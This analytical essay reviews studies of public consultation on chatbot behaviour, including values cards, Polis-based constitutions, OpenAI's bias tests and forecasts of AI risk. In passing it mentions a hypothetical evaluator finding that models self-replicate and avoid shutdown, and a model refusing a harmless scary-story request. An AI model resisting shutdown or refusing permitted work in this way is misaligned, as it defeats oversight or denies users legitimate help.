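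On abortion, the new question depends on the old one. Hardly anyone would want a counselor to help a mother explore her personal conscience about killing her toddler. We accept such open-ended counseling only for decisions we think belong to the person making them. Someone who regards abortion as murder doesn't think this decision belongs to the girl, so accepting a card about "personal conscience" means conceding a large part of what the other side believes. That participant could accept the card while thinking about prayer and personal growth, and realize what she had conceded only when she read a reply.

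Asking everyone what the girl ought to do would have reproduced the deadlock. But the agreement the designers found covers only part of how the chatbot should behave. Opponents can agree that ChatGPT should be kind to her and take her religion seriously. If she writes back, "I've prayed and I want to do it. Where do I go?", those values don't settle whether ChatGPT should give her an address, and the original dispute returns as a question about the chatbot.

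Changing the question is legitimate, and for some prompts it may resolve nearly all the disagreement. For this prompt, it mostly leaves the original dispute unaddressed. People who favor abortion rights may overlook this easily, because a chatbot that respects the girl's conscience and then answers her question is roughly what they already wanted.

### Studies that could decide

Researchers could settle much of this with an inexpensive study. The 95 percent figure needs a harder test, because participants rated one card instead of choosing between several. *AI and My Values* (2026) shows how to run such a test. Its participants compared two charts of their own values, one from a standard survey and one that a language model had inferred from casual conversations, without knowing which was which. They preferred the survey's chart 75 percent of the time. A similar study of values cards could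 offer people their merged card, a card that keeps the conditions they stated, and a card by someone with opposite politics. If they often picked the opponent's card, the two sides might share the value, or the cards might be so general that anybody would accept them. Including a few vague cards that no participant wrote would help distinguish these explanations.

For the stories, researchers would randomly assign people to read a transition or its reverse. Detecting a difference between 80 and 65 percent approval takes about 140 readers for each version, so testing both versions with readers from both parties would take about 560 judgments for each pair of values. A trial of 500 people who read three stories each would produce 1,500 judgments, enough for two pairs. The researchers should therefore pick the pairs that matter most to the dispute, such as a pair with one card about the girl's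 conscience and another about the unborn child.

The most important study would use actual replies. The institute planned to generate replies from the cards and check that participants felt the replies represented their values as intended. Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) offers a standard for judging the results. On a controversial topic, as many people as possible from each side should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve. Replies A and B would presumably fail in opposite directions.

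Researchers could show people on both sides three kinds of reply: ones a model wrote with the winning cards, ones it wrote without them, and ones a person wrote to fit the cards while favoring one side. The replies should cover later turns of the conversation, after the girl has made up her mind, and cases that participants hadn't seen when they endorsed the cards.

| Question | If the cards record agreement | If the cards hide disagreement |
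|---|---|---|
| Do people prefer their merged card to one with their own conditions restored? | Usually | Rarely, especially people with strong views |
| Do they reject the reversed story? | Yes, in both parties | They approve of both versions |
| Do they choose cards differently for different prompts? | Yes, when the cards are a random selection | Hardly at all |
| Do both sides approve of replies based on the cards? | Yes, and more than of replies written without them | One side does, or the cards make no difference |
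| Do both sides say that a slanted reply violates the card? | Yes | Each side objects only to replies that favor the other |

Even if approval were equal, a person could say that a reply fairly includes her perspective and still think that ChatGPT should never have sent it. The woman in the interview might agree that reply B treats her religion with respect, so researchers should also ask her whether she could accept a chatbot that gives that reply.

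## Where people who argue about AI part ways

Even perfect values cards would leave out what people believe will happen after a chatbot replies. Of the four possible sources of disagreement, this is the one the moral graph doesn't record, and it seems to matter more than values in arguments about AI. Much of the evidence comes from *Why They Disagree*, which Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong first posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026. They analyzed what guests said about AI between 2018 and 2026 on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show that features many AI researchers and executives.

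### One argument taken apart

Koçak and colleagues had language models summarize each guest's views on the risks and effects of AI, then break the summaries into 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them. Each premise belongs to one of five types. Most of the examples below come from the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, two guests who disagree about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

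| Type of premise | Example |
|---|---|
| Current fact | No complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely (Yampolskiy) |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will arrive gradually, through slightly smarter systems (LeCun) |
| Causal belief | Gradual progress lets engineers add safeguards at each step (LeCun) |
| Definition | Controlling superintelligence forever is like building a perpetual safety machine (Yampolskiy) |
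| Evaluation | Human contact is preferable to contact with an AI (Andrew Huberman, a neuroscientist) |

LeCun concluded that people exaggerate the catastrophic risks of AI and that gradual development can manage them, while Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The models found that one person could not consistently hold both conclusions, so they searched for the premises that clashed and identified seven disagreements. They then checked whether each disagreement would disappear if the two men settled another, and counted it as a root if it would not.

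LeCun and Yampolskiy's three root disagreements were about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safeguards to keep up, whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether the historical pattern of inventing countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second chance. Their other four disagreements followed from the first of these. One was over analogies. LeCun compared AI to turbojets, which engineers made safe over decades, and Yampolskiy compared safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine.

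Koçak and colleagues comment that this is not a clash of values, because both men treat human extinction as unacceptable. No doubt they do, but the analysis didn't show it, because the arguments as the models extracted them contain no evaluative premises. The men may also disagree about how much safety is enough. Yampolskiy wants a guarantee, while LeCun could admit that there is none and still want to go ahead, as people do with jet engines. The sorting missed this question of how much risk to accept, which is partly a question of values.

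The second and third roots are also nearly the same dispute. In both, LeCun is optimistic about recovering from mistakes, while Yampolskiy assumes there is no second chance, yet one root is classified as causal and the other as factual. The percentages that follow are therefore approximate, despite their decimal places.

### Predictions on extinction and jobs, values on companionship

The researchers repeated this comparison for every optimist and pessimist in three debates: whether AI threatens human existence, how it will affect jobs, and how it will affect human relationships. The table shows the average share of root disagreements of each type. The brackets show each type's share of all premises, since people who mention few values have few chances to disagree about them.

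| Type of disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Current fact | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.7%) |
| Definitional | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

In debates about existential risk and jobs, speakers mentioned values more often than they disagreed about them. The jobs debate was mostly about whether AI will create new jobs to replace those it destroys, as earlier technologies did.

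Individual disputes can differ from the average. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect automation to eliminate jobs, and Dalio accepts that automation is beneficial on average. Even so, two of their four root disagreements were about values, including whether a change that helps most people but harms many others calls for an emergency plan.

Evaluations and definitions together made up 40 percent of the roots in the companionship debate. But the researchers had only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions to compare, and this share did not exceed the share of evaluations and definitions among the premises by a statistically significant amount. Their best example is the disagreement between Huberman and Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion chatbot Replika. Kuyda said that 80 percent of conversations with Replika make users feel better immediately.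 Huberman doesn't dispute that in his argument. He prefers people to have real human contact, so more data on users' moods wouldn't bring the two together.

The companionship debate also offers some support for the idea that many conflicts are illusory. In about three quarters of the pairs of opposed arguments, one person could have held both conclusions. For example, AI companions may comfort lonely people, and companies may also use them to manipulate customers. Nearly two thirds of the pairs about jobs were compatible, but fewer than one in five of the pairs about existential risk were.

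### Reasons to doubt the percentages

The guests are mostly experts or prominent people in technology, who may be more comfortable arguing about mechanisms than about morals. The questions also affect the results. Whether AI will cause human extinction is a question about the future, so we would expect most disagreements about it to be about causes and predictions. A table of arguments about what a chatbot should say to a pregnant girl would probably look different.

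Speakers also leave values unsaid. The models inferred 42.5 percent of the evaluative premises from what the speaker must have believed for the argument to make sense. Koçak and colleagues cite this as a defense, because unspoken values still entered the analysis. But an inferred premise is likely to be one that nobody would reject, and such a premise will never reveal a disagreement. For the historian Yuval Noah Harari, for example, the models supplied the premise that destroying the foundations of human society is undesirable. Inference worked better for Dalio, since both of his disagreements with Altman about values involved inferred premises.

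People checked only the first part of the process. Two doctoral students compared the extracted arguments with the summaries and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. The researchers report no similar check on how the models sorted the disagreements. On existential risk, the two models that worked independently both found 74 percent of the conflicts, and they assigned the same type to 85 percent of the conflicts they both found. The models could still share a bias. The first version of the paper mentions an earlier experiment in which language models diagnosed conflicts in short scenarios nearly as well as people did, but attributed them to causal beliefs too often. Those models were older, but the same error would push the results toward the paper's main finding.

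The low figure for values on existential risk also depends on which disagreements the models classified as roots. Evaluations made up 16 percent of all disagreements in that debate, roughly in line with their share of the premises, but only 11 percent of the roots. The models often classified a dispute about values as the result of a dispute about something else. Sometimes the reverse may have been true, and a guest may have found the case for danger unconvincing because they dislike regulation.

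Even so, values are unlikely to have been the main source of these disagreements. Causal beliefs and forecasts account for two thirds of the roots of disagreement about existential risk and 86 percent of those about jobs. For values to be the main source, the models would have to have mislabeled a great many of those roots.

### Eight weeks of argument about extinction

Koçak and colleagues also point to a project that gave opponents much more time to bring out unspoken values. In the spring of 2023, 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk spent eight weeks trying to find out why. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute presented the findings in March 2024 in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

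*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a study in which half of the participants were skeptics, mostly "superforecasters" with excellent records of predicting world events. The other half were AI safety researchers and other specialists worried about AI. Participants met opponents in video calls and had to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups learned to state the other's arguments well, but their forecasts barely changed.

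| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI surpasses people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes people miserable within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

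Some participants changed their forecasts for reasons unrelated to the discussions. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to how governments and the public were starting to respond to AI. The forecasts also date from 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

The groups agreed that very capable AI is coming and could go badly, but they expected the danger at different times. They looked for events before 2030 that would bring their forecasts together. One of the best candidates was an evaluator's finding that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning whether this had happened would close, on average, only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. If it did happen, their gap would widen from about 23 percentage points to 30, because the concerned participant would become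 much more worried and the skeptic hardly more worried.

Rosenberg and colleagues found a deeper disagreement about what counts as evidence. Skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. Concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone, while concerned participants thought it was that humans would survive alongside something smarter than they are. This is another principle that opponents share but apply in opposite ways, and it concerns evidence rather than values.

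The project supports Koçak and colleagues less than they suggest. Its organizers chose people who disagreed about a probability and asked them to discuss that probability, so the participants had little reason to raise moral disagreements. Still, their comments suggest some shared values. One skeptic called a 1 percent risk high. Another thought that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25 percent chance. People with very different forecasts can therefore agree on what to do if both forecasts are alarming enough.

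### The same values and different predictions

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how a nerve agent affects the body. Most people who ask are students, nurses or readers of thrillers, but one might be planning an attack. Maya and Tom both want people to get useful answers and want to prevent attacks. They even agree on how to weigh these goals, since each would withhold a million useful answers to prevent one attack.

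Maya believes that one answer in 100,000 leads to an attack that wouldn't otherwise have happened. By her estimate, refusing a million times would prevent ten attacks, so she wants the chatbot to refuse. Tom thinks the figure is one in 100 million. Preventing a single attack would mean refusing 100 million useful answers, a hundred times as many as he is willing to give up, so he wants the chatbot to reply. Unlike Ann and Ben, Maya and Tom weigh their values identically. They disagree only about what the replies will do, so further agreement about values can't help them.

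Maya and Tom would both vote for a values card about noticing when information could help someone hurt others. The model would then need an estimate of how likely harm is, either its own or the company's. A card that favored caution whenever a mistake can't be undone would not necessarily settle the matter in Maya's favor, because Tom could endorse that card too and deny that answering is a mistake.

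Shared values are enough for Maya and Tom to agree whenever their estimates are both above or both below one in a million. If a user asks for step-by-step instructions for making the nerve agent, Tom, like Maya, may estimate the danger at well above that and want the chatbot to refuse.

Real disagreements about whether AI should answer questions about weapons may come from different beliefs about facts rather than different values. One of LeCun's premises was that a language model gives no meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons beyond what search engines and libraries already offer, and that building them takes practical expertise a model can't supply. If he is right, refusing such questions prevents very little. Someone who thinks a model can guide a beginner past the difficult steps will want it to refuse, even if they care no more than LeCun does about preventing attacks.

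However, both studies are about AI risk, not chatbot replies. Of the 3,215 topic labels the models gave to the podcast guests' conclusions, 16 were for biological weapons and one was for restrictions on what AI may say. Neither study asked anyone to judge a refusal, so it remains a guess that people who disagree about refusals mostly disagree about consequences.

If the guess is right, a company could ask the public for a conditional rule, such as answering a certain kind of question unless tests show that the answers substantially help beginners. Maya and Tom could both accept that rule today. Researchers could then give one group of beginners a chatbot and another only a search engine, and compare how far each group gets with a harmless task that requires similar skills. This would be much quicker than waiting until 2100 to learn who was right about extinction.

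Maya and Tom would have to agree beforehand on what the result would mean. In the forecasting project, some concerned participants said they would worry more if evaluators found dangerous abilities in AI, while others said they would be reassured that the evaluators were doing their job. Similarly, if the beginners with the chatbot did no better, Tom would conclude that the answers are harmless, but Maya might conclude that the beginners hadn't tried hard enough.

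A conditional rule would do less to settle the dispute over the girl considering an abortion. Both sides might accept a study showing that girls who get a clinic's address from the chatbot are more likely to end their pregnancies. One side would take it as proof that the chatbot does harm, and the other as proof that it helps girls carry out a decision they have already made.

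## Public consultations and surveys on how chatbots should answer

A company can ask people what its chatbot should do without first working out whether they disagree about values or facts. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that involves the public in decisions about technology, invited about a thousand Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. The two organizations turned the winning statements into a constitution, a written list of principles, and trained a model on it.

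*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a consultation whose 1,002 participants matched American adults by age, gender, income and region, but not by political party. All had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with family or friends. The organizers required this because pilot participants recruited without the requirement had submitted a lot of nonsense.

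Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements. They submitted 1,127 statements, and the organizers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant ones. Software then sorted participants by how they had voted and found two opinion groups. To score a statement, the organizers multiplied the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other that did. A statement supported by 90 percent of each group would score 0.81, but one supported by 99 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other would score 0.59.

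The organizers wanted about as many ideas as Anthropic's own constitution contained, so they set the cutoff at 0.723. Because neither share can exceed 100 percent, every statement that passed must have had the support of at least 72 percent of each group. The moral graph's majority rule doesn't guarantee this. But the two groups were not Republicans and Democrats, and Huang and colleagues chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly for privacy, so the project can't show whether the parties agreed.

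### Agreement until people have to choose

Most of the statements were popular. On the median statement, the winning side led by about 75 percentage points. Among the statements that divided the groups, one put the common good above individual rights and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. The constitution includes neither statement, but it does instruct the model to encourage "the common good between humans" and to respect "human autonomy." People supported both values but disagreed about statements that ranked one above the other.

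The model still has to rank the principles whenever they conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left these trade-offs to the model, and that people may agree on a principle but disagree on how to implement it. They suggest showing future participants examples of a model's behavior, so that people can see how a principle would affect it.

One of their examples shows why this would help. The constitution includes the principle "Choose the response that is least scary." The resulting model declined a request for a very scary story about death, while a model trained on Anthropic's own constitution started telling one. The people who voted against a scary AI were probably thinking of threats or manipulation, and many of them might have enjoyed the story.

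Klingefjord and colleagues call the winning statements vague, but their choice of quotations is slightly unfair. One of them, "always do the right thing," does not appear in those words in any principle of the final constitution. The organizers left out another, "The AI should not give advice," because too few people agreed with it. The constitution does contain plenty of better examples of vague wording. Under Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the model should choose the response that "has the most good qualities," the one that is "most worthwhile" and the one that is "most acceptable."

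Even the more specific principles don't determine how a chatbot should answer the girl considering an abortion. An opponent of abortion could cite the principle about harm to "the user or anyone else" to argue against helping her find a clinic, and a supporter of abortion rights could cite the principle about autonomy to argue for it.

Klingefjord and colleagues also used Polis for the two consultations they compared with the moral graph trial. To start the voting in the abortion consultation, they gave participants 25 opening messages that people in the trial had written before the interviewing chatbot asked any questions.

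Comparing agreement on the opening messages with agreement on the values cards could have shown what the interview adds. If people had disagreed about the opening messages on Polis but agreed on the values cards, the interviews would have been partly responsible for the agreement. If people had already agreed on many of the opening messages, slogans would have been less of an obstacle than the designers believe. Their paper links to the votes but compares only how participants felt about each process, not how much they agreed.

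### Judging criteria and replies to the same prompt

OpenAI has come closer to testing whether people who agree on what matters also agree on how a chatbot should reply. In August 2025, it compared the views of more than 1,000 people around the world with its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that participants largely agreed with the document and that the company changed it in response to some of the disagreements.

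Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released a dataset from this work in *CoVal*. Participants from 19 countries each saw up to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects such as universal basic income, and ranked four possible replies to each prompt. They then rated six criteria for a good reply from −10 (the reply should avoid this) to 10 (the reply should do this), and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

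Hitzig and colleagues present the criteria as a way to find the values behind people's preferences, but many of the criteria are about more ordinary things, such as citing studies or using simple analogies. Researchers in this field often use the word "values" loosely. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), 79 percent of the papers it reviewed neither defined nor described what they meant by "values," although 90 percent treated values as measurable. For a company, though, criteria such as citing studies may be more useful than values, because it is easier to check whether a reply follows them.

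To test whether the criteria predict what people like, the researchers scored new replies by how well they met the criteria. They then had 982 people rank three replies to each of up to 20 prompts, drawn from a set of 140. When two replies had different scores, participants preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The scores matched the group's average ranking more often, on about 75 percent of pairs.

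Both results can be true because individual differences cancel out in an average. Suppose six people in ten prefer reply A to reply B. A score that favors A matches the group's ranking but is wrong for the other four. A company that looked only at the group's ranking could easily believe that people want A.

The new replies were also quite similar, since two of the three were rewrites of an earlier favorite, so people may not have cared much which one they got. Rankings were easier to predict when the replies had very different scores. But on the original, more varied replies, the scores matched the group's ranking on only about 60 percent of pairs, even though participants could see those replies when they rated the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the two figures directly.

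None of these figures compares how far participants agreed on criteria with how far they agreed on replies, and Hitzig and colleagues don't report that comparison. It would be the most direct test of whether shared values settle what a chatbot should say. The data should allow it, because OpenAI collected both kinds of judgment from the same people about the same prompts. About 17 people judged each prompt, which makes around 130 pairs of people per prompt. An analyst could find the pairs who wanted the same things from a reply and count how often they also preferred the same reply. Sharing criteria would matter a great deal if those pairs agreed 80 percent of the time and other pairs agreed 55 percent of the time, but would hardly matter if the figures were 60 and 55.

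Even a large difference would need careful interpretation, because participants ranked the replies before they rated the criteria, and some may have chosen criteria to justify a preference they already had. An experiment in which half the participants rated the criteria first would help rule this out. It should also record participants' politics, because agreement among 17 people from around the world is little evidence that Republicans and Democrats would agree.

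### What each party thinks of actual replies

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put contentious political questions, such as whether the United States should abolish the death penalty, to the major chatbots available by late summer 2025. They then showed the replies to a representative sample of Americans and asked whether each one was slanted, and in which direction, but didn't ask about people's values.

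Hall summarizes the results in *AI's Political Architecture*. On average, participants saw a left-wing slant in all the major models except Google's Gemini. They rated Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the furthest left, despite Musk's contempt for "woke" AI. Republicans perceived more left-wing slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also perceived it in three of the five models for which Hall gives results by party.

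Participants also rated the quality of the replies. Republicans and Democrats each rated replies slanted toward their own party higher than the other party did. But both parties, and independents, rated unslanted replies much higher than replies that favored their own side.

This is some of the best evidence that political opponents can agree on how a chatbot should behave without first agreeing on values. Such agreement resembles Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements, in which people accept the same result for different reasons. A Republican may want an unslanted reply because he distrusts technology companies, and a Democrat may want one because she prefers to make up her own mind. Neither has to change their view of the death penalty. These people were also judging chatbot replies, unlike the participants in the moral graph trial.

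How much Democrats and Republicans agreed depends on whose judgment the researchers used to classify a reply as unslanted. If they used the average judgment of everyone who saw it, both parties were praising the same replies. If they used each person's own judgment, a Democrat and a Republican may have praised different replies. Hall doesn't specify which in the summary. People may also call a reply unslanted because they like it. This is a serious concern because Democrats and Republicans perceive the same models differently, so a reply that seems neutral to the average Democrat may seem left-leaning to the average Republican.

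A question about the death penalty is also easier to answer neutrally than the girl's question. Someone who asks whether the country should abolish it can read the arguments for each side without having to act on them, but the girl has to act soon. She may find a balanced summary useless, as participants in the moral graph trial suggested when they preferred helping her think over giving her a list of viewpoints.

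### Neutrality as a substitute for shared values

If people of both parties want neutral replies, a company might not need to map their values. American broadcasting worked partly on this basis from 1949 to 1987, when the Fairness Doctrine required licensed stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. *AI's Political Architecture* describes critics who say many stations responded by avoiding controversial subjects, because they didn't want to give airtime to everyone with an opinion.

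OpenAI has tried to measure neutrality in a way that discourages this kind of silence. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The test counts five things as bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's viewpoint
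- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason

Another model, GPT-5 thinking, scores each reply from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. OpenAI's models showed little bias on neutral or slightly slanted prompts, but more on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1 percent of replies were political, that estimate would allow for bias in up to 1 percent of the political replies.

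The test is more realistic than the multiple-choice questionnaires that researchers often use, and breaking bias into five parts makes it easier to correct. Its weakness is that OpenAI defined bias, wrote the example replies that illustrate the definition, and used its own model to do the grading. Hall reports that language models' grades of political slant often differ from what Americans perceive.

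Writing clearer instructions for the grader may not fix this. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that after an attempt to clarify the criteria AI judges use, the judges agreed more with one another but no more with people. The tests had nothing to do with politics.

Neutrality also can't apply to every question. In February 2024, someone asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had done more harm to society, and it replied that both were bad and people could decide for themselves. Google quickly fixed this. Hardly anyone wants a balanced answer to that question, so people who want neutral replies must also agree on which questions are still open. OpenAI's definition depends on the same judgment, because it requires balanced coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist." Someone who regards abortion as murder could accept this rule but deny that the opposing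 view is legitimate.

### The order against "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality." The order's main example of an ideology that violates neutrality is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Hall wrote later that year that the administration still had not explained how to define or measure ideological bias. That December, the White House budget office told agencies to get documentation from companies about their models and a way for users to report replies that break the principles.

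Participants in Anthropic's consultation could vote for the statement "AI should not be trained with the principles of DEI," but too few agreed for it to enter the constitution. The constitution also omits a statement that AI should address and rectify historical injustices, which the organizers had offered as an example. But it includes a principle that the model should encourage acceptance of people of all races, religions and sexual orientations. Officials could disagree about whether that principle is ordinary courtesy or DEI. User complaints won't settle the matter, since a complaint shows only that somebody considers a reply biased.

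### What people want when they ask for neutrality

Under the public constitution, replies should be objective, reflect all sides, and stick to facts rather than opinion. When Huang and colleagues asked the model trained on it whether climate change is real, its reply offered no judgment of its own but reported an overwhelming scientific consensus that it is. The reply from the model trained on Anthropic's constitution contained only a refusal to judge. Both replies could be called neutral, but only the first would inform a user who wanted to know about the climate.

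Some criteria in OpenAI's dataset conflict more sharply. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The criteria with positive average ratings included stating "a clear moral objection" to discrimination and keeping "a neutral, non-judgmental tone." A very tactful writer might manage both, but a reader who wanted one would probably think the other had spoiled the reply. (Some criteria were rated only by the person who wrote them, so a positive average doesn't always mean that many people agreed.) Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter list of up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. The list for the manager's prompt includes neither the moral objection nor the neutral tone.

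In another prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay." The short list for this prompt requires the reply to keep a neutral tone that avoids personal opinions and to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. The process treated these criteria as compatible. Many supporters of gay rights would agree, because they see equal legitimacy as a basic fact about human dignity. A parent from a conservative church would see the second criterion as a moral opinion on the question the family wants to discuss.

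In OpenAI's scoring, one of its models met both criteria. But the model's reply leaves a blank for the family's own beliefs and asks the parent to teach kindness toward everyone. It never says that the relationships are equally legitimate. Even after participants had written down what they wanted, a person or a model still had to decide whether a reply provided it, and that decision could easily have gone the other way.

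The girl's case raises the same difficulty once she has decided and asks where to go. Everyone judging the chatbot's reply might want it to be neutral but mean different things by "neutral".

| What "neutral" means to them | What the chatbot should do |
|---|---|
| Give both sides equal space | Name a clinic and a center that helps women continue a pregnancy |
| Stick to facts | Name a clinic and explain the law where she lives |
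| Follow the user's own decision | Name a clinic and wish her well |
| Stay out of moral disputes | Tell her to ask a doctor |

OpenAI's test would probably favor the replies that simply answer her, because it penalizes refusals without a valid reason and doesn't require balance when the user has asked for one side. An opponent of abortion would say that a chatbot that names only a clinic has taken a side. Many supporters of abortion rights would say the same of a chatbot that refers a girl who has already decided on an abortion to a center that will try to change her mind.
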